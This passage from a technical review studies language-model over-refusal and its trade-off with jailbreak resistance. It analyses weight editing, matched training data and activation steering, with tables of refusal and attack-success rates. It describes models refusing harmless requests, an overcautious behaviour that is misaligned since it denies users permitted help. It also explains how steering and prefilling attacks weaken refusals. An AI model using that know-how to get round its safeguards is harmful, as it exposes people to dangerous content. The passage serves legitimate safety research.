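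x(W + Δ)vₐ = (σₐ/σ_b) xWv_b.

Here σₐ and σ_b are the standard deviations of the two projections over the training data, and their ratio puts the projections on the same scale. Because the equation must hold for every x, it reduces to

Δvₐ = (σₐ/σ_b) Wv_b − Wvₐ.

Many matrices satisfy this. Zhang and colleagues choose the one with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest overall change to the weights:

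Δ = [(σₐ/σ_b) Wv_b − Wvₐ] vₐᵀ.

Since vₐ has length 1, multiplying Δ by vₐ gives the required vector. The update leaves the output unchanged in every direction perpendicular to vₐ.

For example, suppose the output has two entries, with vₐ = (1, 0), v_b = (0, 1) and a ratio of 1. An output of (2, −3) means that the model is inclined to answer a request it judges harmful. The update replaces the 2 with −3, giving (−3, −3), so the model is now inclined to refuse. The new decision depends only on the judgement, so it will be wrong wherever the judgement is wrong.

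Changing one layer alters the inputs to later ones, so Zhang and colleagues recomputed the vectors and repeated the update up to 30 times. They kept the version that did best on separate validation data. They edited 30 to 60 sublayers per model, choosing them by how accurately their vectors classified requests and how closely those vectors matched the ones at the end of the model.

They scored the results by F1, which here is

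F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts harmless requests that the model answered, FP harmful requests that it answered and FN harmless requests that it refused. LLM-VA raised the average from 0.56 to 0.77. That was 11.45% better than AlphaSteer, an earlier steering method and the best of the alternatives they tried, which implies an average of about 0.69 for AlphaSteer. LLM-VA had the highest score in eight of the 12 models and kept 95.92% of their performance on general tasks.

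The test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so a model that answered everything would have scored 0.67. The unedited models scored below that on average, and AlphaSteer scored barely above it.

### How much the right angle shows

Two vectors can be at right angles even when the quantities they measure are closely related. For example, if every activation lay on the diagonal between two perpendicular axes, its two coordinates would always be equal. The models' ordinary behaviour also shows that whether they refuse depends on harm. Before any editing, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 0.58% of the direct harmful requests in AdvBench and refused 16.57% of the safe questions in XSTest.

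The angle can also depend on the choice of prompts. Zhang and colleagues drew 128 harmful prompts from a safety benchmark called S-Eval and 128 harmless ones from ORFuzzSet, a set built to provoke over-refusal. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that each activation is

h = ya + rb + noise,

where a and b are perpendicular vectors of length 1, y is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and r is 1 if the model refuses and −1 if it answers. Suppose also that half the requests are harmful, that the model refuses half of them, and that it handles a share m wrongly. The average of y times r is then ρ = 1 − 2m. Difference of means gives 2(a + ρb) as the harmfulness direction and 2(b + ρa) as the refusal direction, and the cosine of the angle between them is

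2ρ / (1 + ρ²).

The measured angle changes with the sample, even when the model stays the same. It is about 1° if the model is wrong about 1% of the sampled requests, 37° at 25%, and 90° at 50%.

Support vector machines should depend less on the exact mix of examples than difference of means does. But they too can separate judgement from decision only if the sample includes some mistakes, so drawing on ORFuzzSet was sensible. That choice also means we can infer little from a 90° angle about how often judgement and decision diverge on ordinary requests.

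All the harmful prompts came from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another, so the benign vector may partly detect differences in style between the datasets. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on separate harmful and harmless datasets, and those classifiers failed in a similar way.

Other measurements of the angle give conflicting results. *HARC* examined Llama-3.1-8B, one of Zhang and colleagues' 12 models, and found the harmfulness and refusal directions tightly coupled in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late layers. Zhao and colleagues found low similarity between the directions in Llama 2, which fits the 90° result better, but they took the two directions from different token positions.

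### Testing on the models' own mistakes

Zhang and colleagues say they chose 500 prompts per dataset on which the original models behaved incorrectly, and kept a tenth for testing. If the model under test had originally got every test prompt wrong, its starting score would have been zero, and any change in its behaviour would have counted as an improvement. A model that decided by coin toss would have scored about 0.5.

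The unedited models averaged 0.56, so the selection must have been looser than this, perhaps because the researchers pooled the mistakes of several models. Even so, a test set of hard cases cannot show whether the edit caused mistakes on cases the model used to get right. It also exaggerates the benefit if some of the original mistakes were close calls that any disturbance might have reversed.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a fairer test of the edited models, on five sets of prompts that they had not used for training. Averaged over the 12 models, F1 rose only from 0.70 to 0.73. It fell in three models, and without two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4, the average would have fallen too. AlphaSteer scored 0.69, slightly below the unedited models. The next table shows results for three of the models on three of the sets.

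| Model | Version | Attack success, AdvBench | False refusals, XSTest | False refusals, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 0.58% | 16.57% | 48.22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LLM-VA | 7.69% | 6.63% | 46.85% |
| Mistral-v0.3-7B | Original | 54.42% | 3.87% | 7.28% |
| Mistral-v0.3-7B | LLM-VA | 27.31% | 10.50% | 37.30% |
| Phi-4-4B | Original | 0.58% | 17.68% | 58.83% |
| Phi-4-4B | LLM-VA | 0.58% | 11.60% | 18.73% |

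Llama and Mistral both show the familiar trade-off between refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones, and they moved in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the method adapting to each model's initial bias, but moving the refusal threshold would produce much the same results. The results for the smaller Phi-4 model are more promising. It refused far fewer harmless requests and answered no more of AdvBench's harmful ones, although its attack success rate on OR-Bench's harmful prompts rose from 2.14% to 7.63%. The harmful prompts in these unseen sets are mostly direct requests, so the results provide little evidence about jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the inconsistency to differences in how the benchmarks define harm.

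### What a second signal could achieve

The earlier threshold example shows how much a stronger link between judgement and decision could help. On the single score, the means for pseudo-harmful and jailbroken requests were only 0.5 apart, with a standard deviation of 1. The best threshold lies halfway between the means and misclassifies Φ(−0.25) of each kind, so the balanced error, the average of the two error rates, is 40%.

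Now let the second entry, m, be the model's judgement of harm, with means of 0 for pseudo-harmful requests and 3 for jailbroken ones. Suppose that the model refuses according to s + βm, where s is the original score and β is the strength of the link. The gap between the two means becomes 0.5 + 3β and the standard deviation √(1 + β²), so

d′ = (0.5 + 3β) / √(1 + β²),

and the balanced error at the best threshold is Φ(−d′/2). The last column of the table repeats the calculation for attacks that also lower the judgement of harm, so that the means of m are only 1 apart.

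| Strength of the link, β | Balanced error if attacks leave the judgement intact | Balanced error if attacks also lower it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 27% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 33% |
| 1 | 11% | 30% |
| 6 | 6% | 30% |

A moderate link (β = 1) would be enough to get most of the possible improvement. LLM-VA goes further and in effect uses only m, which gives an error of 7% in the first case and 31% in the second.

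The last column shows why the results on perceived harm matter. If an attack removes most of the difference in judgement, even the best link leaves an error of about 29%, so a developer would need to improve the judgement itself.

### A weak link that developers can repair

The separate-steps and single-boundary views both predict that merely lowering a model's tendency to refuse makes jailbreaks succeed more often. Unlike the single-boundary view, the separate-steps view also predicts that making refusal depend more on the judgement of harm can reduce both over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests. On this view, the trade-off between these errors comes from a weak link between judgement and refusal, which developers can repair. Any jailbreaks that still work after a good repair should mostly be ones that also make the model judge the request less harmful.

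Refusal rates alone cannot show which repair a model needs. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of how models respond to encoded prompts, points out that an attack may damage a model's judgement of harm or only prevent the model from acting on it. Damaged judgement calls for more or better safety data, while a broken link between judgement and refusal calls for a change in how the model uses what it already represents. The researchers tried to tell the two apart from the model's activations, but they withdrew the attempt because their classifier was too unreliable. *HARC* attempts the second repair by training the link directly.

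Strengthening the link between judging harm and refusing would also make the model act on more of its mistaken judgements of harm. Wang and colleagues' classifiers labelled 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe questions as malicious. A model whose refusals followed a signal like that would over-refuse at least as often as Llama 2, which fully refused 38% of the same questions.

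## The view that training teaches models to refuse the wrong cues

A harmful training request usually contains a good deal that is harmless, but the usual training loss rewards the model for refusing the request as a whole. Xue and colleagues argue that models therefore learn to refuse the harmless parts as well. Röttger proposed an early form of this idea in an article in *Tackling Exaggerated Safety in Large Language Models*, attributing over-refusal to over-sensitivity to certain words. Xue and colleagues extend the idea from single words to phrases and activities.

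### Refusal triggers

Xue and colleagues give the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as real customers. Only the deception is harmful, but training pairs the whole request with a refusal, including harmless cues such as making a video, endorsing a product and beginning with "Can you help me". They call these cues refusal triggers.

To extract the triggers, they had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request and write a harmless request that kept them all. They repeated the extraction if GPT-4o would not answer the new request. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally and securely.

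GPT-4o then reworded each trigger at three levels of distance from the original. Level 1 changes the words but keeps every object, event and action. Level 2 may drop one of them. Level 3 may drop any number, so the filing cabinet request becomes a general one about obtaining documents safely from an office. The table shows how often two models refused these requests before and after safety training with α = 0.2.

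| Request | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.63% | 71.37% | 22.18% | 66.94% |
| Level 1 | 3.23% | 70.56% | 16.63% | 66.13% |
| Level 2 | 3.21% | 64.26% | 14.86% | 62.25% |
| Level 3 | 2.01% | 45.38% | 3.21% | 31.73% |

The Llama 3 model had already lost most of its tendency to refuse. Llama 2 was trained on replies that began with a few words of agreement before the refusal, which teaches a model to refuse even after it has started to comply.

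Paraphrasing made almost no difference, so the models had not simply memorised the wording. Removing content made more difference, as we would expect if the harmless subject matter had become a cue. But Xue and colleagues did not include unrelated harmless requests in this comparison, so we can't tell from it how much of the refusal is specific to triggers.

They also compared activations and found that, among ordinary requests, those Llama 2 refused after training lay closer to the triggers than those it answered. However, a request close to a trigger is probably also close to the harmful request the trigger came from, so the single-boundary view predicts the same result.

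### How one wrong cue can cause both errors

Suppose a model scores each request as

s = w₁ · harm + w₂ · wording,

where the harm signal is 1 for clearly harmful content and the wording signal is 1 for wording typical of harmful training requests. Training should give harmful requests, (1, 1), a score of 1 and general harmless requests, (0, 0), a score of 0. Any two weights that add up to 1 will do. If both start at zero, training raises them equally, because the two signals always appear together, and both end at 0.5.

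If the training data also includes harmless requests worded like the harmful ones, (0, 1), with a target score of 0, only w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 fit all three kinds of example.

| Request | Harm, wording | Score with general harmless data | Score with matched harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pseudo-harmful | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Harmful, in unfamiliar wording | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
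| Harmful but disguised, in familiar wording | 0.4, 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

If the model refuses requests that score above 0.5, training on general harmless data leaves both the pseudo-harmful request and the unfamiliar harmful one at exactly 0.5. Training on matched data corrects both. Adding more general data would at most move the threshold, because both signals are zero in those examples, which therefore provide no information about how to divide the weight between the signals.

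In the last row, the model used to refuse the disguised request mainly because of its wording, so it answers once it ignores the wording. A wrong cue can therefore make a model refuse harmful requests that it does not recognise as harmful.

### Why correct labels are not enough

Developers can label every example correctly and still get this result, because training a model on one request also changes its response to others. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this effect in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. When a model learns to refuse request x, its probability of refusing another request x′ rises roughly in proportion to K(x′, x), a similarity computed from gradients, which describe how small changes in the model's parameters affect its output. K stayed high between harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful throughout safety training, so the training did little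 to separate them.

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 20,000 general instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe refusals. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B then refused more than 90% of harmful requests, but also more than 20% of pseudo-harmful ones. In a smaller Qwen model, even the probability of refusing an ordinary question about hurricanes reached about 10% during the early and middle phases of training.

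Chen and colleagues examined training that also includes pseudo-harmful requests with helpful answers. For one such request, let

m = log p(refusal) − log p(answer),

so that a higher m means a stronger preference for refusing. One small training step on harmful examples changes m by approximately

η⟨g_r − g_a, g_h⟩.

Here η is the step size, g_h is the average gradient of the loss on the harmful examples, and g_r and g_a are the gradients of the loss for refusing and for answering the pseudo-harmful request. In Llama 2, g_h was more similar to g_r than to g_a, so training on harmful examples tended to raise m. Training on a helpful answer to the pseudo-harmful request lowers m again, but the model over-refuses if that decrease is too small.

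*ProSafePrune* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem inside the trained model, where requests that only look harmful carry too strong a signal of harm.

### Harmless examples matched to the triggers

To fix this, Xue and colleagues pair the triggers with helpful answers and use them as the harmless part of the training data. They compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. The table gives their results for the Llama 3 model.

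| Test | Before safety training | With general data | With matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: everyday requests (Koala) | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| Refused: school maths problems (GSM-8K) | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Refused: database tasks (SQL-1K) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Refused: OR-Bench-Hard | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| Answered: harmful requests (SorryBench) | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |
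| Answered: harmful requests (HEx-PHI) | 84.55% | 0% | 2.12% |

Training on the matched data led to far fewer refusals of harmless requests, with about a ninetieth as many examples. The model still refused more harmless requests of every kind than it had before safety training, including 59.21% of OR-Bench-Hard, the hardest part of OR-Bench. These figures come from Xue and colleagues and contradict their statement that over-refusal fell below its original level.

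Harmful answers on SorryBench rose from 1.36% to 7.95%, or from about 6 to 36 of its 450 requests. This is nearly a sixfold increase, though small beside the 85.71% the model started with. We would expect a much larger increase if the model had only become less likely to refuse. A model that could not tell the two benchmarks apart would refuse them equally often, so if it refused 59% of OR-Bench-Hard, it would answer about 41% of SorryBench. The model must have learned something about the difference from the matched data.

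The loss of safety depended on the training method. With reinforcement learning, switching from general to matched data raised harmful answers on SorryBench from 8.22% to 25.33%, while refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell from 98.48% to 57.09%.

The tests mostly use plain harmful requests, which are the least likely to reveal a loss of safety margin. The exception is Llama 2, which Xue and colleagues tested with prefilling attacks, where the attacker supplies the beginning of the model's reply. The attacks' success rate on SorryBench rose from 18.22% with general data to 25.11% with matched data.

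The true loss of resistance could also be smaller than reported, because Xue and colleagues judge replies by whether they contain refusal phrases. A model trained on matched examples might answer a request about breaking into a cabinet by explaining how to open one legally, and that reply would count as a successful attack.

The maths results are harder to explain. With general data, the model refused 95.75% of school maths problems, more than the 71.37% reported for the triggers themselves. Xue and colleagues suggest that words such as "inject" and "drop" are risky in some contexts and ordinary in databases, but this hardly applies to school arithmetic. Perhaps the model learned a different wrong cue, answering requests written in Alpaca's style and refusing most others, much as Wang and colleagues' classifiers learned the phrasing of their datasets. Matched examples would prevent this,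 because they resemble the harmful requests in style and differ mainly in harm.

The examples' similarity to the triggers mattered more than their number. When Xue and colleagues built the harmless data from level 3 rewordings, the model refused 60.34% of the everyday requests and answered 4.23% of the harmful requests in SorryBench, both slightly worse than with Alpaca. With level 2 rewordings, it refused 54.56% and answered 3.46%. Only the original triggers reduced over-refusal substantially, and they also led to the highest rate of harmful answers.

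### Jailbreak framing as a cue

The style of a jailbreak can become a cue for refusal. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes over-refusal to harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks because they use role-play, hypothetical scenarios or personas. An eight-billion-parameter model refused such prompts 17.5% of the time. The researchers sampled four replies to each prompt, and for 91% of the prompts they got at least one that was not a refusal, which they used as a training example. If each reply had independently had a 17.5% chance of being a refusal, that figure would have been more than 99.9%, so the model must refuse some of these prompts fairly consistently.

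A model that refuses role-play in general will resist role-play jailbreaks even if it doesn't recognise the harmful request inside them. Training it on harmless role-play removes that protection, unless it also learns to recognise the harm. The model would still refuse plain harmful requests, because those refusals never depended on the role-play framing. This could produce the pattern that Goyal and Daumé found, though they changed their models by steering, not training.

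### Giving borderline harmful examples less weight

A developer can also leave the harmless data alone and reduce the influence of the harmful examples that most resemble it. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* proposes a method, MOSR, that does this. The researchers translated the activations at intermediate layers into words. Malicious requests produced words such as "sorry", harmless ones produced words such as "sure", and over-refused requests produced both, as we would expect if they lie at the border between the other two groups.

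MOSR trains a model to move its activations on harmful material away from their original values, so that the model becomes less able to produce such material. It measures the cosine similarity cᵢ between each harmful example and the average of 1,000 over-refused requests, and gives the example the weight

wᵢ = exp(−cᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−cⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over the examples in the batch and T controls how unequal the weights are. With T = 1 and two examples whose similarities are 0.9 and 0.1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.69. MOSR also places a short harmful opening before each refusal in the training data, so that the model has more context when it refuses.

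The researchers tested real jailbreaks, including optimised suffixes, encoded requests and requests hidden in code. The table shows attack success averaged over these and other attacks, and over-refusal averaged over three benchmarks.

| Model | Attack success, original | Attack success, MOSR | Over-refusal, original | Over-refusal, MOSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 13.71% | 8.61% | 40.31% | 25.36% |
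| Mistral 7B | 46.06% | 12.17% | 13.51% | 21.04% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.13% | 17.07% | 15.12% | 14.81% |

Llama 3 improved on both measures. Mistral became much harder to jailbreak but refused more harmless requests, and Qwen2.5 barely changed.

These figures combine the effects of safety training and the measures against over-refusal. To separate them, the researchers ran the same safety training without those measures. In Llama 3, adding the measures cut refusals on OR-Bench-Hard from 74.67% to 41.70%, while attack success on HarmBench barely changed, from 11.67% to 11.25%. In Mistral, refusals fell from 49.96% to 27.94%, but attack success doubled from 11.25% to 22.71%.

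If we treat every failed attack as a refusal, d′ rises from about 0.5 to 1.4 in Llama 3, but only from 1.2 to 1.3 in Mistral. The same method seems to have made Llama 3 better at telling the two kinds of request apart, while in Mistral it mostly moved the refusal threshold. The Mistral result fits Chen and colleagues' earlier warning that giving harmful examples less weight could weaken refusal of genuinely harmful requests.

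### Repetitive refusals and the variance of activations

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting and Structural Disruptions* that models memorise the highly repetitive refusals in safety data and then use them too widely. In one widely used safety dataset, only 4.8% of two-token sequences in the replies were distinct, compared with 20.5% in general instruction data.

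A one-billion-parameter Llama model was fine-tuned on mixtures with different shares of safety data. False refusals on XSTest rose from 63% with no safety data to 84% when safety data made up 40% of the mixture, and to 97% when it made up all of it. Safety data cannot explain the 63%, so much of the over-refusal here must have another source.

Their remedy, the variance concentration loss, adds a term to the training loss. They take activations from a range of middle layers and find the directions along which these vary most, called principal components. If σⱼ² measures the variation along component j, the added term is

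−(σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_d²),

where d is the number of components and k is small. Training lowers the loss, so it increases the share of the variation that lies along the first k components. In other words, the formula rewards concentration. The abstract describes the term as a penalty on excessive concentration, which it blames for false refusals, whereas the methods section agrees with the formula. This leaves the reason for the method's success unclear.

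In Liu and colleagues' jailbreak tests, the one-billion-parameter model's score for safe behaviour rose from 78% to 89% on a set of role-play jailbreaks and from 76% to 86% on JailbreakBench. The share of safe XSTest questions it answered rose from 51% to 86%. An eight-billion-parameter model improved by similar amounts. These results are evidence that training can reduce unsafe responses and over-refusal together, but they provide little evidence about whether wrong cues cause these errors.

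### Moving the boundary or redrawing it

If models over-refuse because they have learned the wrong cues, training on harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones should help them tell the two apart, whereas training on harmless data in general should only make them refuse both less often. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful test of this. The researchers wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics.

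Training only on refusals raised the refusal rate for manipulative requests from 9.47% to 84.75%. It also cut unsafe replies on three general safety benchmarks from 26.26% to 0.14%, although all the harmful training examples were political. But the model also refused 74% of XSTest's safe questions, up from 2%, so it had apparently learned to refuse much more than political manipulation.

The researchers then wrote harmless counterparts to the harmful training requests, on the same topics but with a different intent, and added about 5,000 of them to the training data. They tested the resulting model on 1,539 new pairs of harmful and harmless requests. It refused 4.16% of the harmless requests, down from 32.94%, and 87.72% of the harmful ones, down from 91.88%.

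In signal detection terms, d′ rose from 1.84 to 2.89. If training had only moved the threshold, the same drop in false refusals would have cut refusal of the harmful requests to about 54%. The boundary itself must have changed, at least for plain requests on this one topic. The pairs contain no jailbreaks, so they do not test whether the model also lost a cue that protected it from disguised requests.

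Another experiment by López-Ávila and colleagues suggests that the answers to the harmless requests matter, as well as the requests' placement. They kept almost exactly the same general harmless requests but replaced answers from an outside dataset with the model's own, after checking that these were not refusals. False refusals on XSTest fell from 15.20% to 5.20%, with a modest increase in unsafe replies. The requests were no closer to the harmful ones than before, so the improvement must have come from the answers.

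## Does steering against over-refusal weaken resistance to jailbreaks?

Steering gives a fairly direct test of the single-boundary view because, unlike training, it applies the same operation to every request.

### Removing only the false refusals

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, tried to remove a model's mistaken refusals while keeping its proper ones. They used difference of means to compute two vectors. They got the "true refusal vector", v, by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. They got the "false refusal vector", w, by subtracting the same harmless average from the average on pseudo-harmful requests. They used 128 requests of each kind, and the harmful and pseudo-harmful sets included only requests that the model was inclined to refuse.

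The two vectors overlapped. When the researchers ablated w from Llama 2 7B, the model stopped refusing pseudo-harmful requests but also answered nearly half of the harmful ones. They therefore subtracted the part of w that lies along v:

w′ = w − λ v vᵀ w,

where v has length 1 and λ sets how much of the overlap to subtract. With v = (1, 0), w = (0.6, 0.8) and λ = 1, the result is w′ = (0, 0.8), which is orthogonal to v. Ablating w′ sets an activation's second entry to zero and leaves the first entry, which carries the signal of plain harm, as it was.

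| Vector removed from Llama 2 7B | Harmful requests answered | OR-Bench-Hard requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% |
| True refusal vector | 93.0% | 100% |
| False refusal vector, unmodified | 46.1% | 100% |
| False refusal vector, orthogonal part only | 3.1% | 65.6% |

Removing the orthogonal part made all five models answer more OR-Bench-Hard requests, with increases of 13 to 51 percentage points. The share of plain harmful requests they answered rose by at most four points on each of two test sets, and their scores on general tests barely changed.

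Some over-refusal remained. With λ = 1, Llama 2 7B still declined to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, saying this was neither safe nor hygienic. With λ = 0.6, it gave the steps. Lowering λ also made the models answer harmful requests more often, though the increase was much more gradual in Llama 2 13B than in the other models.

These results count against the simplest version of the single-boundary view. If refusal depended only on an activation's component along the true refusal vector v, ablating w′, which is orthogonal to v, would change nothing. Instead, it eliminated about 60% of Llama 2 7B's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard. But Wang and colleagues made w′ orthogonal only to the true refusal vector from the same layer and token position, and then ablated it at every layer, so it could still have overlapped with true refusal elsewhere in the model.

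Their safety tests used plain harmful requests, including 100 from JailbreakBench, which despite its name also supplies undisguised requests.

### Five steering methods and 2,500 jailbroken requests

Goyal and Daumé tested Wang and colleagues' method and four others on requests with and without jailbreaks. They used two Llama models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, a Qwen model with 7 billion and a Gemma model with 2 billion.

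Difference of means is the simplest of the other methods. A linear probe is a classifier trained to separate activations for wanted and unwanted replies, and its weights serve as the steering vector. A supervised steering vector is trained directly to make the wanted replies more likely. ReFT-r1 combines the training objectives of the probe and the supervised vector.

The wanted examples paired harmless and pseudo-harmful requests with helpful answers, and the unwanted ones paired pseudo-harmful requests with refusals. In the main experiment, Goyal and Daumé also included refusals of plain harmful requests among the wanted examples, so that steering would preserve proper refusals. They then tuned each method to make the model answer as many pseudo-harmful requests and as few plain harmful ones as possible. They didn't use jailbroken requests in the training or the tuning.

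The researchers tested the steered models in three ways. The first test covered general ability, including fluency, factual knowledge and school maths. The second used plain harmful requests. The third combined 100 harmful requests with each of 25 jailbreak prompts from a public collection, giving 2,500 jailbroken requests. The researchers measured safety as one minus the harmfulness score that Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, gave to the replies.

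The next table gives the results for the larger Llama model. PHTest and OR-Bench-Hard are both sets of pseudo-harmful requests, and the steering examples came from PHTest.

| Steering method | PHTest answered | OR-Bench-Hard answered | Safety, plain requests | Safety, jailbroken requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Difference of means | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
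| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.30 |

Safety on jailbroken requests fell by between 0.19 and 0.30, from a starting value of 0.55. Goyal and Daumé also describe this as a 35% to 55% loss of resistance to jailbreaks, which is the fall relative to the starting value. On plain requests, only the linear probe caused a statistically significant fall, of 0.10.

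Safety on jailbroken requests fell less in the other three models, by 0.05 to 0.18 in Qwen, 0.08 to 0.15 in the smaller Llama and 0.10 to 0.16 in Gemma. Steering preserved general ability in nearly every case, so the loss of safety was not simply a result of general damage to the models. The exception was the supervised vector in Qwen, which cut the model's score on the knowledge test from 0.62 to 0.33.

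Including plain harmful requests in the steering examples gave little protection. Without them, the larger Llama's safety on jailbroken requests fell by 0.27 to 0.32. With difference of means, it fell by 0.28 whether or not the examples included plain harmful requests.

### Why the orthogonal method still fails on jailbreaks

The experiment confirms Wang and colleagues' result for plain requests. Their method reduced safety on these by 0.03 in the larger Llama and slightly increased it in the other three models. But on jailbroken requests, it reduced safety by 0.25 in the larger Llama and by between 0.09 and 0.12 in the others.

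This may be because the method protects only the direction that separates openly harmful requests from harmless ones, and jailbreaks tend to weaken the signal along that direction. Suppose a model refuses when an activation's two entries sum to more than 1. The first entry is the signal along that direction, and the second is whatever else makes a request look suspicious, such as its wording.

| Kind of request | Activation | Sum before | Sum after removing the second entry |
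|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | (3, 1) | 4 | 3 |
| Pseudo-harmful | (0.4, 1) | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Jailbroken | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Before the change, the model refuses all three requests: the harmless one, the plain harmful one and the jailbroken one. Afterwards, it refuses only the plain harmful one. The second entry had caused the model to refuse both the harmless request and the jailbroken one. The same outcome follows from Xue and colleagues' account of wrong cues.

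### How well a moved threshold explains the losses

On the single-boundary view, steering against false refusals should make jailbreaks succeed more often and reduce safety more on jailbroken requests than on plain ones. Goyal and Daumé's main experiment tested five methods on four models. In all 20 combinations, the model answered more of PHTest and became less safe on jailbroken requests. Safety fell more on jailbroken requests than on plain ones in 19 combinations, and by the same amount in the other.

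The view also implies that methods which reach the same false refusal rate should leave a model equally vulnerable to jailbreaks. This holds quite well in Qwen, where three methods raised the answer rate on PHTest to 0.94 and left safety on jailbroken requests at 0.42, 0.44 and 0.46. It fails in the larger Llama, where difference of means and Wang and colleagues' method left the model about equally vulnerable, although the first removed only about a quarter of its refusals on OR-Bench-Hard and the second removed all of them.

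The supervised vector fits the view even less well. It made the larger Llama answer fewer OR-Bench-Hard requests (0.22 instead of 0.43) and still reduced safety on jailbroken requests by 0.19. Goyal and Daumé state in their abstract that all the methods reduce over-refusal, but they make an exception for this one in their results section.

We can also use the signal detection formulas to check the size of the losses. The linear probe cut the larger Llama's refusals of PHTest from 16% to 6%, which lowers z from −0.99 to −1.55. If steering only moved a threshold, z would fall by the same 0.56 for jailbroken requests, from 0.13 to −0.43, and the safety score would be 0.33. The table repeats this calculation for each model, treating the safety score as a refusal rate.

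| Model, steered with the linear probe | PHTest refused, before and after | Jailbroken safety, before | Jailbroken safety, predicted | Jailbroken safety, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 16%, 6% | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 16%, 6% | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 32%, 3% | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 37%, 26% | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The prediction is exact for Gemma and roughly right for two other models, but badly wrong for the smaller Llama. Steering removed nearly all of that model's false refusals and weakened its resistance to jailbreaks far less than moving the threshold would have. Adding one vector to every activation cannot make a linear score better at separating requests, so either the model's later layers respond differently to different kinds of request, or the scores for those kinds have very different spreads. The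 calculation is rough in any case, because Goyal and Daumé counted refusals of PHTest by their wording but judged harmful replies by their content.

### Where the jailbroken requests lie

To explain the losses, Goyal and Daumé plotted activations at the last token of the request along their first two principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. Adding a jailbreak prompt to harmful requests moved them much closer to harmless ones. Steering makes the model more willing to answer by shifting its activations along directions that separate harmless requests from harmful ones. Goyal and Daumé argue that this also makes the model more willing to answer harmful requests that resemble harmless ones.

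The plots are weaker evidence than the error rates. They show only two components of activations that have several thousand dimensions, and jailbroken requests may differ from harmless ones in the dimensions left out. In the smaller Llama's plot, jailbroken requests also shift towards harmless ones, yet before steering the model was almost as safe on jailbroken requests as on plain ones (0.92 against 0.95). A jailbroken request can evidently lie near harmless ones in the plot without the model answering it.

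The smaller Llama may have lost so little resistance partly because most requests had a large safety margin, so steering changed few answers, as in the threshold example.

### When plain refusals fail too

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, found that steering can also badly weaken a model's refusal of plain harmful requests. They considered a developer who steers a model to be more useful and then offers it to the public, including attackers who cannot see or change the steering.

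They built a compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the beginning of a refusal and the beginning of a helpful answer. They built a second vector, which makes a model reply in JSON (a structured data format), by comparing instructions with and without a request for JSON. The table shows how often the models refused 100 ordinary harmless requests and how often they answered 400 plain harmful requests from HarmBench.

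| Model | Harmless refused, original | Harmless refused, compliance steering | Harmful answered, original | Harmful answered, JSON steering | Harmful answered, compliance steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9% | 6% | 0% | 11.5% | 16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 0% | 2% | 20% | 38.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | 1% | 3.2% | 15.5% | 25.5% |

For Llama 3, compliance steering prevented two refusals in a hundred harmless requests but raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. The benefit may be larger than measured, because the harmless requests were ordinary ones and most over-refusal involves pseudo-harmful requests. Ordinary requests lie so far from the decision boundary that their refusal rate is a poor measure of how far it has moved.

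The two studies chose their steering strengths differently, which may explain much of the difference on plain requests. Goyal and Daumé tuned theirs to preserve refusal of plain harmful requests. Xiong and colleagues aimed for good answers to harmless questions and, as their appendix describes it, a low refusal rate on harmful questions from another benchmark. A careful developer would want to keep refusal of harmful questions high, so the 38.5% probably overstates how much careful compliance steering would weaken it. Xiong and colleagues also built their vector entirely from contrasts between refusing and complying, without including harmful requests that the model should still refuse.

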